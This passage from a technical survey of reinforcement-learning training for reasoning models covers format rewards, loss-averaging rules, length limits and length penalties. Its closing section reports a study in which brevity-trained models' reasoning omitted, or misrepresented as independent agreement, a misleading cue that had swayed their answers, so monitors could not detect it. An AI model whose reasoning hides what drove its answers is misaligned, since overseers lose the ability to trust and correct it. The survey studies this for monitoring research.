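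Plesner and colleagues could not tell from their records how much of the improvement came from format alone. Some of it may have, because many early responses ran out of tokens before producing a code block. When they made the test results random, their format penalty remained accurate, so the model could still learn to write code blocks in that run.

The team can also make the baseline fairer by testing the untrained model with its best prompt and a more lenient rule for extracting answers, or by training a control rewarded only for format, as Zhu and Kang did in their study of wrong labels. Pass@k gives further evidence, because a model that only lacks the format should produce a readable correct answer given enough attempts. Zeng and colleagues found that their trained 24-billion-parameter model still led its base model by at least 13 points at up to 128 attempts, so it had probably learned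 more than format. The pass@k test fails if the base model almost never produces the format.

### When a format reward is worth having

A team should first measure how often the untrained model produces the format. Suppose it solves a problem 20% of the time but formats only 5% of its answers correctly, independently of whether they are right. Only 1% of rollouts then earn a reward, and 8% of groups of 8 give a signal. If every answer had the right format, 83% of groups would give one. The easiest remedy is a better prompt, followed by a more lenient extraction rule or a small set of examples with reasoning of the length the team wants from the model.

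If these don't help, a format bonus can get training started. In the same example, 34% of groups contain both formatted and unformatted answers, so the model would learn the format much faster than from the correctness reward alone. The team should remove the bonus once nearly all responses have the format, because after that it adds little except an occasional large penalty for a single unformatted response.

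Keeping a format reward throughout training makes sense when other software needs something in the output that the correctness check ignores, as in the tool-calling experiment. The reward should then have a small weight after normalisation, or be given only to correct answers.

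## Why do answers grow longer during training?

Reasoning models often write longer answers as training goes on. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew throughout its run, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason more deeply. That is one possible cause, since longer reasoning can solve more problems and so earn more reward. The other is the formula that averages the loss over tokens, which can favour longer answers whether or not the extra reasoning helps. The choice of formula can change answer length a great deal, but it usually has only a small effect on the best accuracy a run reaches.

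### When longer reasoning earns more reward

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model first trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer. When the developers raised the limit to 16,000, the average answer grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens within 500 steps, and the AIME 2024 score rose with it, from 55% to 62%. Both then levelled off. Part of the gain in score may have come from the model finishing more answers within the new limit.

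Answers don't always grow longer during training. *Logic-RL* (2025) compares two runs. In one, accuracy improved while answers became slightly shorter, and in the other, answers kept growing but accuracy did not improve. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that plain GRPO shortened answers to questions about audio recordings almost to nothing, because the model could earn the reward without writing out its reasoning.

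Directly encouraging longer answers tends to hurt performance. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tested several ways of doing this, and all of them made answers longer. But accuracy fell in every variant except one, and the model finished a smaller share of its answers.

### Three ways to average the loss

GRPO gives each rollout one advantage but computes a separate loss term for every token, so the program needs a rule for combining these terms. Let $\phi_{i,t}$ be the clipped term for token $t$ of rollout $i$, $L_i$ the rollout's length, $n$ the group size and $L_{\max}$ a constant such as the token limit. For one group, the main rules are:

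| Rule | Objective | Weight of each token in rollout $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Per rollout (GRPO) | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_t\phi_{i,t}$ | $1/(nL_i)$ |
| Per token over the group (DAPO) | $\frac{1}{\sum_j L_j}\sum_i\sum_t\phi_{i,t}$ | $1/\sum_j L_j$ |
| Fixed constant (Dr. GRPO) | $\frac{1}{nL_{\max}}\sum_i\sum_t\phi_{i,t}$ | $1/(nL_{\max})$ |

DAPO averages the loss over the tokens in each problem's group of answers, so every problem counts equally. Some programs average over all the tokens in the batch instead, so a problem whose answers average 10,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one whose answers average 1,000.

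Suppose a group has two wrong rollouts, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 10,000, and two correct rollouts of the same lengths. The wrong ones have an advantage of −1 and the correct ones +1. With $L_{\max}$ = 16,000, each token gets the following push, in millionths:

| Rollout | Per rollout | Per token over the group | Fixed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −250 | −45 | −16 |
| Wrong, 10,000 tokens | −25 | −45 | −16 |
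| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +250 | +45 | +16 |
| Correct, 10,000 tokens | +25 | +45 | +16 |

The per-rollout rule gives every rollout the same total weight and divides it evenly among the rollout's tokens. A token in the short wrong answer therefore gets ten times the penalty of a token in the long one. Training discourages the choices that ended the short answer early much more than the choices that kept the long one going, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct answers the effect is reversed, and training favours short ones. The other two rules give every token the same weight, regardless of which of the four rollouts it belongs to.

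The preference for short correct answers can also do harm. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to list the objects in crowded images, where a complete answer has to be long. Early in training, short lists were more likely to have a positive advantage, which pushed the model towards listing too few objects. The per-rollout rule strengthened this effect, so the developers replaced the rule with a fixed constant.

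In the example, each correct rollout has a wrong one of the same length, so the pushes towards longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones cancel out. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) expect the bias to have only a modest effect in plain GRPO, because correct and wrong rollouts contribute about equally. The bias matters more when their contributions are unequal.

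Verma points out that one line of code determines the averaging rule and that many engineers don't know they are choosing one. Liu, Chen and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, examined five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided the loss by the length of the response, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that this comes from pretraining, where every text sequence has the same length and dividing by it changes nothing. Length growth in projects that used this code may therefore come partly from the averaging rule. It is less clear whether this applies to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because its published objective has no such division.

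### Telling the two causes apart

The clearest test is to change only the loss, as Liu, Yin and colleagues did with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that reads images. Answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO, which computes one probability ratio for the whole rollout. They also kept GSPO and changed the data. Answers became shorter when the model trained on a set of questions about images, but longer when they added DAPO's mathematics problems, which need more reasoning. Either the loss or the problems can therefore determine whether answers grow or shrink.

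Liu, Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. At first, answers grew longer as the reward rose under both methods, as expected if longer reasoning helped. Once the reward's growth slowed, answers kept getting longer only under GRPO. The model trained with Dr. GRPO also wrote much shorter wrong answers on test problems, without losing accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the averaging rule.

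Other evidence fits the same explanation but is weaker:

- In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), another GRPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, wrong answers grew longer while correct ones stayed about the same length. The per-rollout rule would have this effect. However, as a model learns the easier problems, its remaining wrong answers come increasingly from hard ones, which take longer to work through. The average wrong answer could therefore get longer under any rule.
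- *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the loss fell as answers grew in a PPO run, and concludes that minimising the loss drives the growth. Dividing a penalty by a greater length does make the loss smaller, but two quantities that change together over one run don't show which causes the other.

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the argument for Dr. GRPO. The team trained a trillion-parameter model and at first summed the token losses without dividing by length, to make its short answers longer. The answers grew too long and repetitive, and small differences between the sampling and training software accumulated over their length until training collapsed. The team then trained the original base model to imitate the shortest correct answers, with redundant parts removed, and switched to per-rollout averaging for the next stage of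 reinforcement learning to stop answers from growing again.

So to limit growth in answer length, one team stopped dividing by length and another started. Both choices can make sense, because dividing by length reduces the effect of every long answer on training, whether the answer is right or wrong. When a base model writes short answers, its longer ones are probably correct more often, so the division slows growth. Later, when the longest answers are mostly failures, the division reduces their penalty. This explanation is untested, and Tang and colleagues also removed the KL penalty when they changed the rule, so their run is not a controlled comparison.

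### Growth on problems the model already solves

Answers can also grow on problems that give no learning signal. *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed problems on which every rollout was correct from the start. Neither the reward nor the averaging rule can act directly on these zero-variance groups, but the answers still became longer, on both training and test problems. Training the base model to imitate written solutions, instead of using reinforcement learning, had the same effect.

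Words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a check or a new attempt, became more common in answers to both easy and hard problems. Wu, Chen and colleagues conclude that the model learns these habits on hard problems, where they help, and then applies them everywhere. So longer answers to easy problems don't show whether the reward or the loss started the growth.

To investigate why answers are growing longer in a particular run, an engineer can plot the pass rate, the length of correct answers and the length of wrong answers on a fixed set of problems. If wrong answers keep growing after the pass rate has levelled off, another averaging rule is worth testing.

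### How token averaging weights right and wrong answers

Giving every token the same weight creates a different problem, because long rollouts then have more influence in total. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so correct and wrong rollouts start out balanced. Once each advantage counts once per token, they no longer are. *EviRover* (2026), which describes an agent that searches for visual evidence, gives the imbalance as

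$$\sum_i L_iA_i=n\,\mathrm{Cov}(L,A),$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(L,A)$ is the covariance between length and advantage in the group. If wrong answers are longer, the covariance is negative and pushes away from wrong answers outweigh pushes towards correct ones. Suppose the two correct rollouts in a group have 1,000 and 3,000 tokens and the two wrong ones have 2,000 and 10,000. Wrong answers then get three quarters of the total weight.

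A few long rollouts can also dominate the update. *EviRover* calculates the effective number of rollouts as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i L_i)^2}{\sum_i L_i^2}.$$

If seven rollouts have 1,000 tokens each and the eighth has 10,000, the group has an effective size of only 2.7. This makes the update noisier, especially for agents, whose failed searches can produce very long rollouts.

The fixed-constant rule has the same relative weights within a group, so it shares both problems. However, if we ignore clipping and omit the division by the standard deviation, the rule is statistically unbiased, because the sum of all the token terms gives, on average, the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. The imbalance is still a concern because it can make training less stable.

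Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, propose averaging over the tokens of correct and wrong rollouts separately:

$$J=\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{T_+}\sum_{i\,\text{correct}}\sum_t\phi_{i,t}+\frac{n-k}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{T_-}\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}}\sum_t\phi_{i,t}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of correct rollouts, and $T_+$ and $T_-$ are the total numbers of tokens in the correct and wrong ones. In the example above, the correct rollouts get half of the weight and the wrong ones get the other half, and each half is split equally among its tokens. A long wrong answer therefore gets the same penalty per token as a short one in the same group. But if all the wrong answers become longer, the penalty per token still falls, so the method doesn't completely remove the original length bias.

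They compared the three rules in DAPO's training system, with groups of 16 and 500 steps. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics and coding benchmarks, in percent. The first number is the best score during training and the second is the score at the end:

| Model and training data | Per rollout | Per token | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
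| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

Balanced averaging and token averaging both peak at about 42%, averaged over the four settings. At the end of training, the averages are 40.2% for balanced averaging, 39.3% for the per-rollout rule and 38.4% for token averaging, so the main benefit of balanced averaging is a smaller decline late in the run. A team that keeps its best checkpoint would gain much less. On Qwen3-1.7B with Polaris data, balanced averaging ended behind the per-rollout rule in the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, at 55.5% compared with 57.3%.

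The researchers suggest that token averaging works better when lengths vary widely but correct and wrong answers have similar average lengths. They expect the per-rollout rule to work better when lengths vary less but wrong answers are clearly longer. Their measurements on the two models fit this pattern, though two models are too few to confirm it.

Huang and colleagues also found that, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the loss stayed well above zero with token averaging but close to zero with the other rules. This is mostly arithmetic, because before the policy changes, the loss equals the negative of the imbalance divided by the number of tokens. The positive loss confirms that wrong answers were longer, but not that the imbalance did harm. Token averaging still reached a higher peak than the per-rollout rule on this model.

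### Length bias in GSPO

GSPO does not remove the length bias. Its ratio for a rollout is

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/L_i},$$

where $o_i$ is the whole rollout. The exponent keeps ratios for long and short answers on a similar scale, but it also puts the factor $1/L_i$ back into each token's update.

GSPO clips whole rollouts, so it discards many more tokens at a time than GRPO. With a wider upper limit, clipping removes more wrong rollouts than correct ones. Correct rollouts then dominate what is left, and among these the factor $1/L_i$ favours short answers. Liu, Yin and colleagues say this is why answers became shorter in their GSPO run.

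Their method, LUSPO, multiplies each rollout's loss by its length:

$$J=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L_i\,\min\big(s_iA_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(s_i,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big).$$

This cancels the factor $1/L_i$ and gives tokens the same relative weights as the fixed-constant rule. Long rollouts therefore have more total influence, as they do under that rule. It doesn't change which rollouts the clipping removes.

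The results on mathematics were:

| Model and test | Before training | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of four benchmarks | 25.5% | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME 2024 | 60.0% | 76.7% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME 2025 | 57.2% | 59.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average answer in tokens | – | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, average answer in tokens | – | 6,757 | 11,014 |

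These gains are much larger than those of balanced averaging, but the LUSPO models also wrote answers that were 51% and 63% longer. The comparison doesn't show whether the LUSPO models would still be ahead with the same number of tokens. The mathematics results also don't include a GRPO run, so part of the improvement may come only from correcting a weakness of GSPO.

The researchers did test GRPO on six benchmarks with images, where it averaged 44.0%, compared with 43.6% for GSPO and 45.6% for LUSPO. When they added the mathematics problems that kept GSPO's answers from shrinking, LUSPO still led GSPO by 45.9% to 43.6%. LUSPO therefore probably has benefits beyond preventing a collapse in length.

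### Choosing a rule

Khatri and colleagues compared three ways of averaging the loss: per rollout, over the tokens of each problem's group, and over all the tokens in the batch. In their early runs, averaging over each problem's group reached the highest performance ceiling, so they chose it for ScaleRL. But when they put per-rollout averaging back into the finished recipe, the ceiling didn't clearly change, and they count the averaging rule among the choices that mainly affect efficiency.

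Khatri and colleagues' recipe may hide some of the effect because it interrupts long reasoning and makes the model give its answer, which limits answer length under every rule. Without this limit, a rule that favours length can increase the compute needed for every rollout and eventually make training unstable, as happened to Tang and colleagues. Khatri and colleagues also did not test a fixed constant or balanced averaging.

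Averaging over the tokens of each group is a reasonable default for GRPO and CISPO. If wrong answers are much longer than correct ones and accuracy falls late in the run, balanced averaging is worth trying, since it needs no extra rollouts. Teams using GSPO should check whether answers are getting shorter and, if so, multiply each rollout's loss by its length. Engineers comparing averaging rules should report average length alongside accuracy, because a two-point gain may not be worthwhile if every answer takes 50% more tokens.

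## How should long answers be limited?

Every training run has a token limit, and how the team treats rollouts that reach it becomes part of the reward, even if the team doesn't intend it. A loose limit affects few rollouts, but a tight one teaches the model to write less, and some teams use it for that purpose. With suitable training settings, a plain cut-off shortens answers about as well as more elaborate penalties. The right length is less clear, because shortening answers heavily can lower accuracy and hide what influenced them.

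### Treating truncated rollouts

A rollout that reaches the limit usually contains no final answer, so the verifier rejects it. Scoring it as wrong needs no extra code, but it also discourages reasoning that may have been close to the right answer. The alternative is to leave truncated rollouts out of the loss. In a group with 3 correct, 2 wrong and 3 truncated rollouts, the advantages are:

| Treatment | Correct | Wrong | Truncated |
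|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as wrong | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Left out of the group mean and the loss | +0.82 | −1.22 | none |

Excluding answers that are cut off at the length limit from training avoids penalizing good but unfinished work. However, it also shrinks the batch and means a model isn't penalized for repeating itself until it reaches the limit. In the *Tricks or Traps* experiments, excluding these answers did little to improve long reasoning.

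DAPO's overlong penalty instead lowers the reward gradually as an answer approaches the limit:

$$R_{\text{length}}=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{L_{\max}-L}{L_{\text{cache}}}-1,\,-1,\,0\right),$$

where $L$ is the answer's length, $L_{\max}$ the limit and $L_{\text{cache}}$ the width of the zone before it. Khatri and colleagues tested this with a limit of 14,000 tokens and a zone of 2,000. An answer of 12,000 tokens has no penalty, and one of 13,000 gets 1,000/2,000 − 1 = −0.5. They applied the penalty only to correct answers, which otherwise earned +1, while wrong ones earned −1. A correct answer of 13,000 tokens therefore still earned 0.5, far more than a wrong one.

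A program can also interrupt the reasoning and prompt the model for an answer. At a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, ScaleRL inserts a sentence saying that time is up, and the model then has about 2,000 tokens to write its solution. Varying the interruption point prepares the model for different reasoning lengths. The verifier gets an answer to check, so a long rollout can still earn a reward.

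Replacing the interruptions in the finished recipe with DAPO's penalty did not improve results. An engineer can therefore choose whichever is easier to build, at least when few rollouts reach the limit.

The share of rollouts truncated at the length limit deserves more attention, because a rise is a useful warning of instability. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with batches of 768, training usually became unstable once 10% to 15% of rollouts were truncated, and it didn't recover without intervention. With ScaleRL, the share stayed below 5% for most of the run on the 8-billion-parameter model and below 2% on the larger one, which may have followed the instruction to stop more reliably. Truncation may be a symptom of instability as much as a cause, since a model that has begun to ramble will reach the limit more often.

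### Choosing and raising the limit

A reasonable starting limit is one that the untrained model rarely reaches. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, chose 16,000 tokens because fewer than 10% of rollouts exceeded it at the start of training.

A higher limit can lead to better results later in training. In ScaleRL, the model learned more slowly with a 32,000-token limit than with a 14,000-token one, but had a higher performance ceiling. The longer limit eventually gave better results on AIME problems as well as on held-out training problems.

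This suggests starting with a short limit, so that each update takes less compute, and raising it when progress slows. DeepSeek and *AceReason-Nemotron* both raised the limit partway through training. But Khatri and colleagues tested their two limits in separate runs, so their results don't show whether switching partway would match using the long limit throughout.

When the length limit is raised in stages, a first limit below the model's usual answer length acts as a length penalty and may remove useful reasoning. In the *AceReason-Nemotron* run, answers grew again after the limit increased, so the effect is at least partly reversible. To decide when to raise the limit, a team can let the model finish a sample of truncated rollouts. If many turn out to be correct, the limit is cutting off answers that would have been rewarded.

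### Penalties that shorten reasoning

Some teams want answers much shorter than the model would naturally write, because every token costs money and time once the model is in use. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The main designs are:

| Design | Reward for an answer of length $L$ |
|---|---|
| Tight limit | $c$ if the answer ends within the limit, otherwise 0 |
| Linear cost on correct answers | $c\,(1-\gamma L)$ |
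| Position within the group (Kimi k1.5) | $c+\beta\ell$ |
| Target length (L1) | $c-\alpha\,\lvert b-L\rvert$ |
| Cost scaled by difficulty (ALP) | $c-\beta L\max(\hat p,\,1/n)$ |

The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the length penalty. A tight limit does not penalize answers that are already short enough, while a linear penalty gives a higher reward to the shorter of any two correct answers.

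Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares each answer with the shortest and longest in its group:

$$\lambda=\frac12-\frac{L-L_{\text{shortest}}}{L_{\text{longest}}-L_{\text{shortest}}}.$$

A correct answer gets $\ell=\lambda$, and a wrong one gets $\ell=\min(0,\lambda)$, so a wrong answer never gets a bonus for being short. If lengths range from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens gets +0.25 and a wrong one of the same length gets 0.

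L1 puts a randomly drawn target of $b$ tokens in each training prompt and reduces the reward if the answer is longer or shorter. After training, users can choose the length themselves. ALP instead sets a penalty per token in proportion to $\hat p$, the share of correct answers in the problem's group of rollouts. With 16 rollouts, the penalty per token is 16 times as high on a problem the model always solves as on one it solves once.

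### When length outweighs correctness

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn a small length cost into a large one, just as it enlarges a small format bonus. Suppose every answer, right or wrong, loses 0.05 points per 1,000 tokens:

| Group of four | Lengths in tokens | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct, then one wrong | 2,000, 2,000, 10,000, 2,000 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.50, −0.10 | +0.86, +0.86, −0.12, −1.59 |
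| All correct | 2,000, 2,000, 2,000, 2,400 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.88 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| All wrong | 1,000, 5,000, 5,000, 5,000 | −0.05, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

In the first group, the long correct answer has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely. In the second, an answer with 400 extra tokens gets the same negative advantage as a wrong answer would among three correct ones. In the third, training favors short wrong answers as strongly as it would favor a lone correct answer. A smaller penalty per token would help the first group but leave the other two unchanged, because the division cancels the change. Applying the penalty only to correct answers fixes the third group but not the second.

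A tight limit avoids the second problem, since all correct answers within the limit earn the same reward.

### The DLER recipe

Earlier attempts to shorten answers with a tight limit often reduced accuracy. Liu, Dong and colleagues argue in *DLER*, an Nvidia study from October 2025, that the training algorithm caused this loss, not the penalty. They trained R1-Distill models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on DeepScaleR's 40,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. Any answer over 4,000 tokens received no reward. They then changed three settings of plain GRPO.

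**Batch-level normalisation.** With a tight limit, a group may contain only one correct answer that happened to finish in time, and GRPO gives that answer a very large advantage. Lite PPO reduces this advantage by dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. In the 7-billion-parameter run, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling under GRPO. With batch-level normalisation, it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3 points higher at a similar length.

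Clipping affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of them were words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper clipping limit let the model keep learning from these tokens and prevented entropy collapse.

**Refilled batches.** Early in training, none of the 16 rollouts earned a reward on nearly half of the problems, mostly because they ran out of tokens. Later, all 16 succeeded on about 40% of the problems. When the program discarded these groups and sampled replacements, answers first became much shorter and then grew again towards the limit. Without this refilling, they settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit.

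With all three changes, the results were as follows. Accuracy is in percent, averaged over 16 answers per problem:

| Model | Average length in tokens | MATH | AIME 2024 | AMC | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 10,499 | 84.3 | 29.8 | 62.0 | 38.4 | 44.1 |
| After DLER | 2,466 | 87.0 | 34.4 | 70.5 | 43.6 | 48.3 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 7,747 | 93.6 | 55.4 | 82.9 | 49.8 | 58.2 |
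| After DLER | 2,405 | 94.2 | 55.6 | 84.4 | 53.9 | 60.5 |

Answers became 77% shorter for the smaller model and 69% shorter for the larger one, with no loss of accuracy on any benchmark. Much of the reduction came from wrong answers. On AIME, the larger model's wrong answers fell from 736 reasoning steps to 131, and its correct ones from 245 to 108.

The DLER runs also began with far more truncation than the level at which Khatri and colleagues saw training break down. But truncation then fell because the model could quickly learn to finish within the limit, whereas it was rising in the unstable runs.

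"No loss" here is relative to the model before training. Reinforcement learning without such a tight limit might have raised accuracy further. DeepScaleR, which started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, scored 37.0% and 42.3% on AIME 2024 in two other teams' tests, compared with 34.4% for DLER. The test settings differ, but a tight limit may well lead to lower accuracy on hard problems than a looser one.

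A stronger starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron, also did less well. With a limit of 6,000 tokens, its answers became about 55% shorter, but its AIME score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues blame the public training data, which may be too easy for this model. They recovered the score by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled by 0.7, to the original model, and answers were still 46% shorter than at the start. The test has only 30 problems, so both the drop and the recovery could be noise.

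The limit can also depend on difficulty. In another 150 steps of training, problems that the model solved at least half of the time had a limit of 2,000 tokens, and the rest kept 4,000. Answers became another 15% shorter on the smaller model and 10% shorter on the larger one. Average accuracy barely changed, although the larger model lost 1.7 points on AIME.

### Does the form of the penalty matter?

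Liu and colleagues then used the same recipe with several other length penalties, including a variant of L1 and one called Laser. Each gave a different balance between length and accuracy, but none was clearly better than the plain limit on both. Models trained with Laser and the DLER settings were more accurate than the models Laser's developers had published, at similar or shorter lengths. The plain limit needs the least compute because the program can stop each rollout at the limit, whereas the L1 variant and Laser need complete answers.

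Results from another study, *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), support the same conclusion. The study tested ThinkPrune, an earlier method that also uses a 4,000-token limit, on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. ThinkPrune scored 85.5% on MATH-500 with 3,235 tokens per answer, while DLER scored 87.0% on MATH with 1,652. However, DLER was trained on far more problems, so the algorithm may not explain the whole difference.

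Peng and colleagues themselves blame the penalty. With a linear cost on correct answers, a correct rollout's reward minus the group mean is

$$(1-p)-\gamma\,(L_i-p\,\bar L_{\text{correct}}),$$

where $p$ is the share of correct rollouts and $\bar L_{\text{correct}}$ their average length. The formula compares each length with only a fraction $p$ of the average. If a quarter of the rollouts are correct and average 8,000 tokens, a correct answer of exactly that length counts as 6,000 tokens too long. At a cost of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, its centred reward drops from 0.75 to 0.45.

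This argument is incomplete because GRPO then divides by the standard deviation. If all the correct answers have the same length, their rewards are still equal, and the division restores the original advantages. The problem is therefore greater for algorithms that skip this step.

Their remedy is to compute a separate length advantage among the correct answers only:

$$A_i=A_i^{\text{correctness}}-\beta\,p\left(s_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s_j\right),$$

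where $k$ is the number of correct rollouts, the sum runs over the other correct ones, and $s_i$ is a score between 0 and 1 that rises with length relative to these answers. The length terms add up to zero, so correct answers as a whole lose nothing. The factor $p$ weakens the pressure on hard problems. Results for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, as accuracy and average tokens, were:

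| Training | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% / 1,683 | 21.9% / 12,158 | 65.0% / 6,612 |
| No length penalty | 85.1% / 1,921 | 25.0% / 11,202 | 68.1% / 6,061 |
| GRPO with linear cost | 76.1% / 421 | 23.3% / 10,160 | 64.6% / 4,747 |
| ThinkPrune, 4,000-token limit | 83.2% / 1,138 | 25.2% / 8,879 | 66.7% / 4,590 |
| Separate length advantage | 85.0% / 1,211 | 26.5% / 9,616 | 68.5% / 4,908 |

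The separate length advantage gave the best accuracy, but this method also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. A fixed penalty reduced accuracy most clearly on GSM8K, the easiest test, where answers shrank to 421 tokens, although Peng and colleagues had expected the most harm on hard problems. The GSM8K result is consistent with the worked example, where length alone determines the update when every answer in a group is correct.

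Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, looked for the cause of such collapses. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with GRPO and a bonus for short correct answers, and varied the weight of a second term that depended on the length of wrong answers. On MATH-500, the runs ended as follows:

| Weight on the length of wrong answers | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
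| Untrained model | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 0, first seed | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second seed | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that any continuous length signal on wrong answers makes collapse likely. But one of the two runs without it also collapsed, so the bonus for correct answers alone may have caused all four collapses. Their printed formula also gives long wrong answers a higher reward than short ones, but their explanation requires the opposite.

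The broader comparison is more convincing. All eight methods that applied a continuous length signal to wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the six others. GRPO with a simple length penalty on every answer fell to 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens.

The paper's own method, ACOER, rewards brevity only in correct answers, measures it against a moving average of recent lengths, and weakens the bonus when accuracy drops. It kept 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens, although accuracy on the hardest MATH-500 problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The paper reports only one ACOER run, so these results could be due to chance. The stable run in the table shows that this can happen.

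The form of the penalty matters a lot under plain GRPO, where dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn small differences in length into full-sized advantages. Liu and colleagues' claim holds better once batch-level normalisation has removed most of this effect. The most direct test would be to run the penalties that collapsed in Lee and colleagues' study with the DLER settings, but nobody has done this yet. Until then, a plain length limit with those settings is the safest choice. A team that has to keep GRPO's division should at least leave the length of wrong answers out of the reward.

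### Is there a best length?

Nohara and colleagues found that the most accurate model was often one with answers of intermediate length. They trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters with DAPO's settings and varied the strength of several length penalties. As answers grew, accuracy usually rose to a peak and then levelled off or fell, on both mathematics and code. Different forms of penalty gave similar curves, which further supports Liu and colleagues. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. Qwen3-1.7B, however, did at least as well without a penalty as with the best one.

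Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and found that as reasoning grew longer, the most common answer was right more often, but individual answers became more scattered. Suppose that with short reasoning, the most common answer is right on 70 of 100 problems, and 90% of samples agree with it. With long reasoning, it is right on 80 problems, but only 75% of samples agree. Ignoring any correct samples on the remaining problems, the accuracy of a single answer falls from 63% to 60%, while the accuracy of a majority vote rises from 70% to 80%. A team that plans to vote among several answers should therefore allow longer reasoning than one that uses a single answer.

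Where the peak falls probably also depends on how long training lasts. These runs lasted 180 to 480 steps, and the models with long answers might have caught up with more training, as ScaleRL's run with a longer limit did. An engineer can use the peak to choose a penalty for a run of similar size, but it probably isn't a fixed property of the model.

### Can people still follow shortened reasoning?

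Developers also read a model's reasoning, or have another model read it, to detect unwanted behaviour. Monitorability is the degree to which such a reader can tell what influenced an answer. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that monitorability tends to be higher when a model reasons for longer, so training for brevity could plausibly reduce it.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues tested this on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026). They trained each model with a tight limit, with target lengths and with Kimi k1.5's penalty. They then added a misleading cue to the input, such as a remark that most colleagues favour a wrong diagnosis. A second model read only the reasoning and judged whether the cue had changed the answer. Its score, from 0 to 1, combines how often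 it detected a real influence and how well it avoided false alarms.

Moderately shortening the reasoning lowered scores only slightly. When the cue was the user's opinion, no model's score fell by more than 0.08, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. With the medical cues, most losses were 0.1 or less, but a target of 512 tokens lowered the score by more than 0.2 for all three models. The loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning than on its final length.

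With the 512-token target, Qwen3-8B appeared to ignore the cue in 40% of the answers that followed it, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached independently. A reader would have little reason to suspect either kind of answer.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness, by testing whether the reasoning on one case helps to predict the model's answer to a similar case. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently, which makes them harder to predict however much they write. This loss isn't inevitable, since Kimi k1.5's penalty made Qwen3-8B's reasoning 65% shorter and slightly more faithful.

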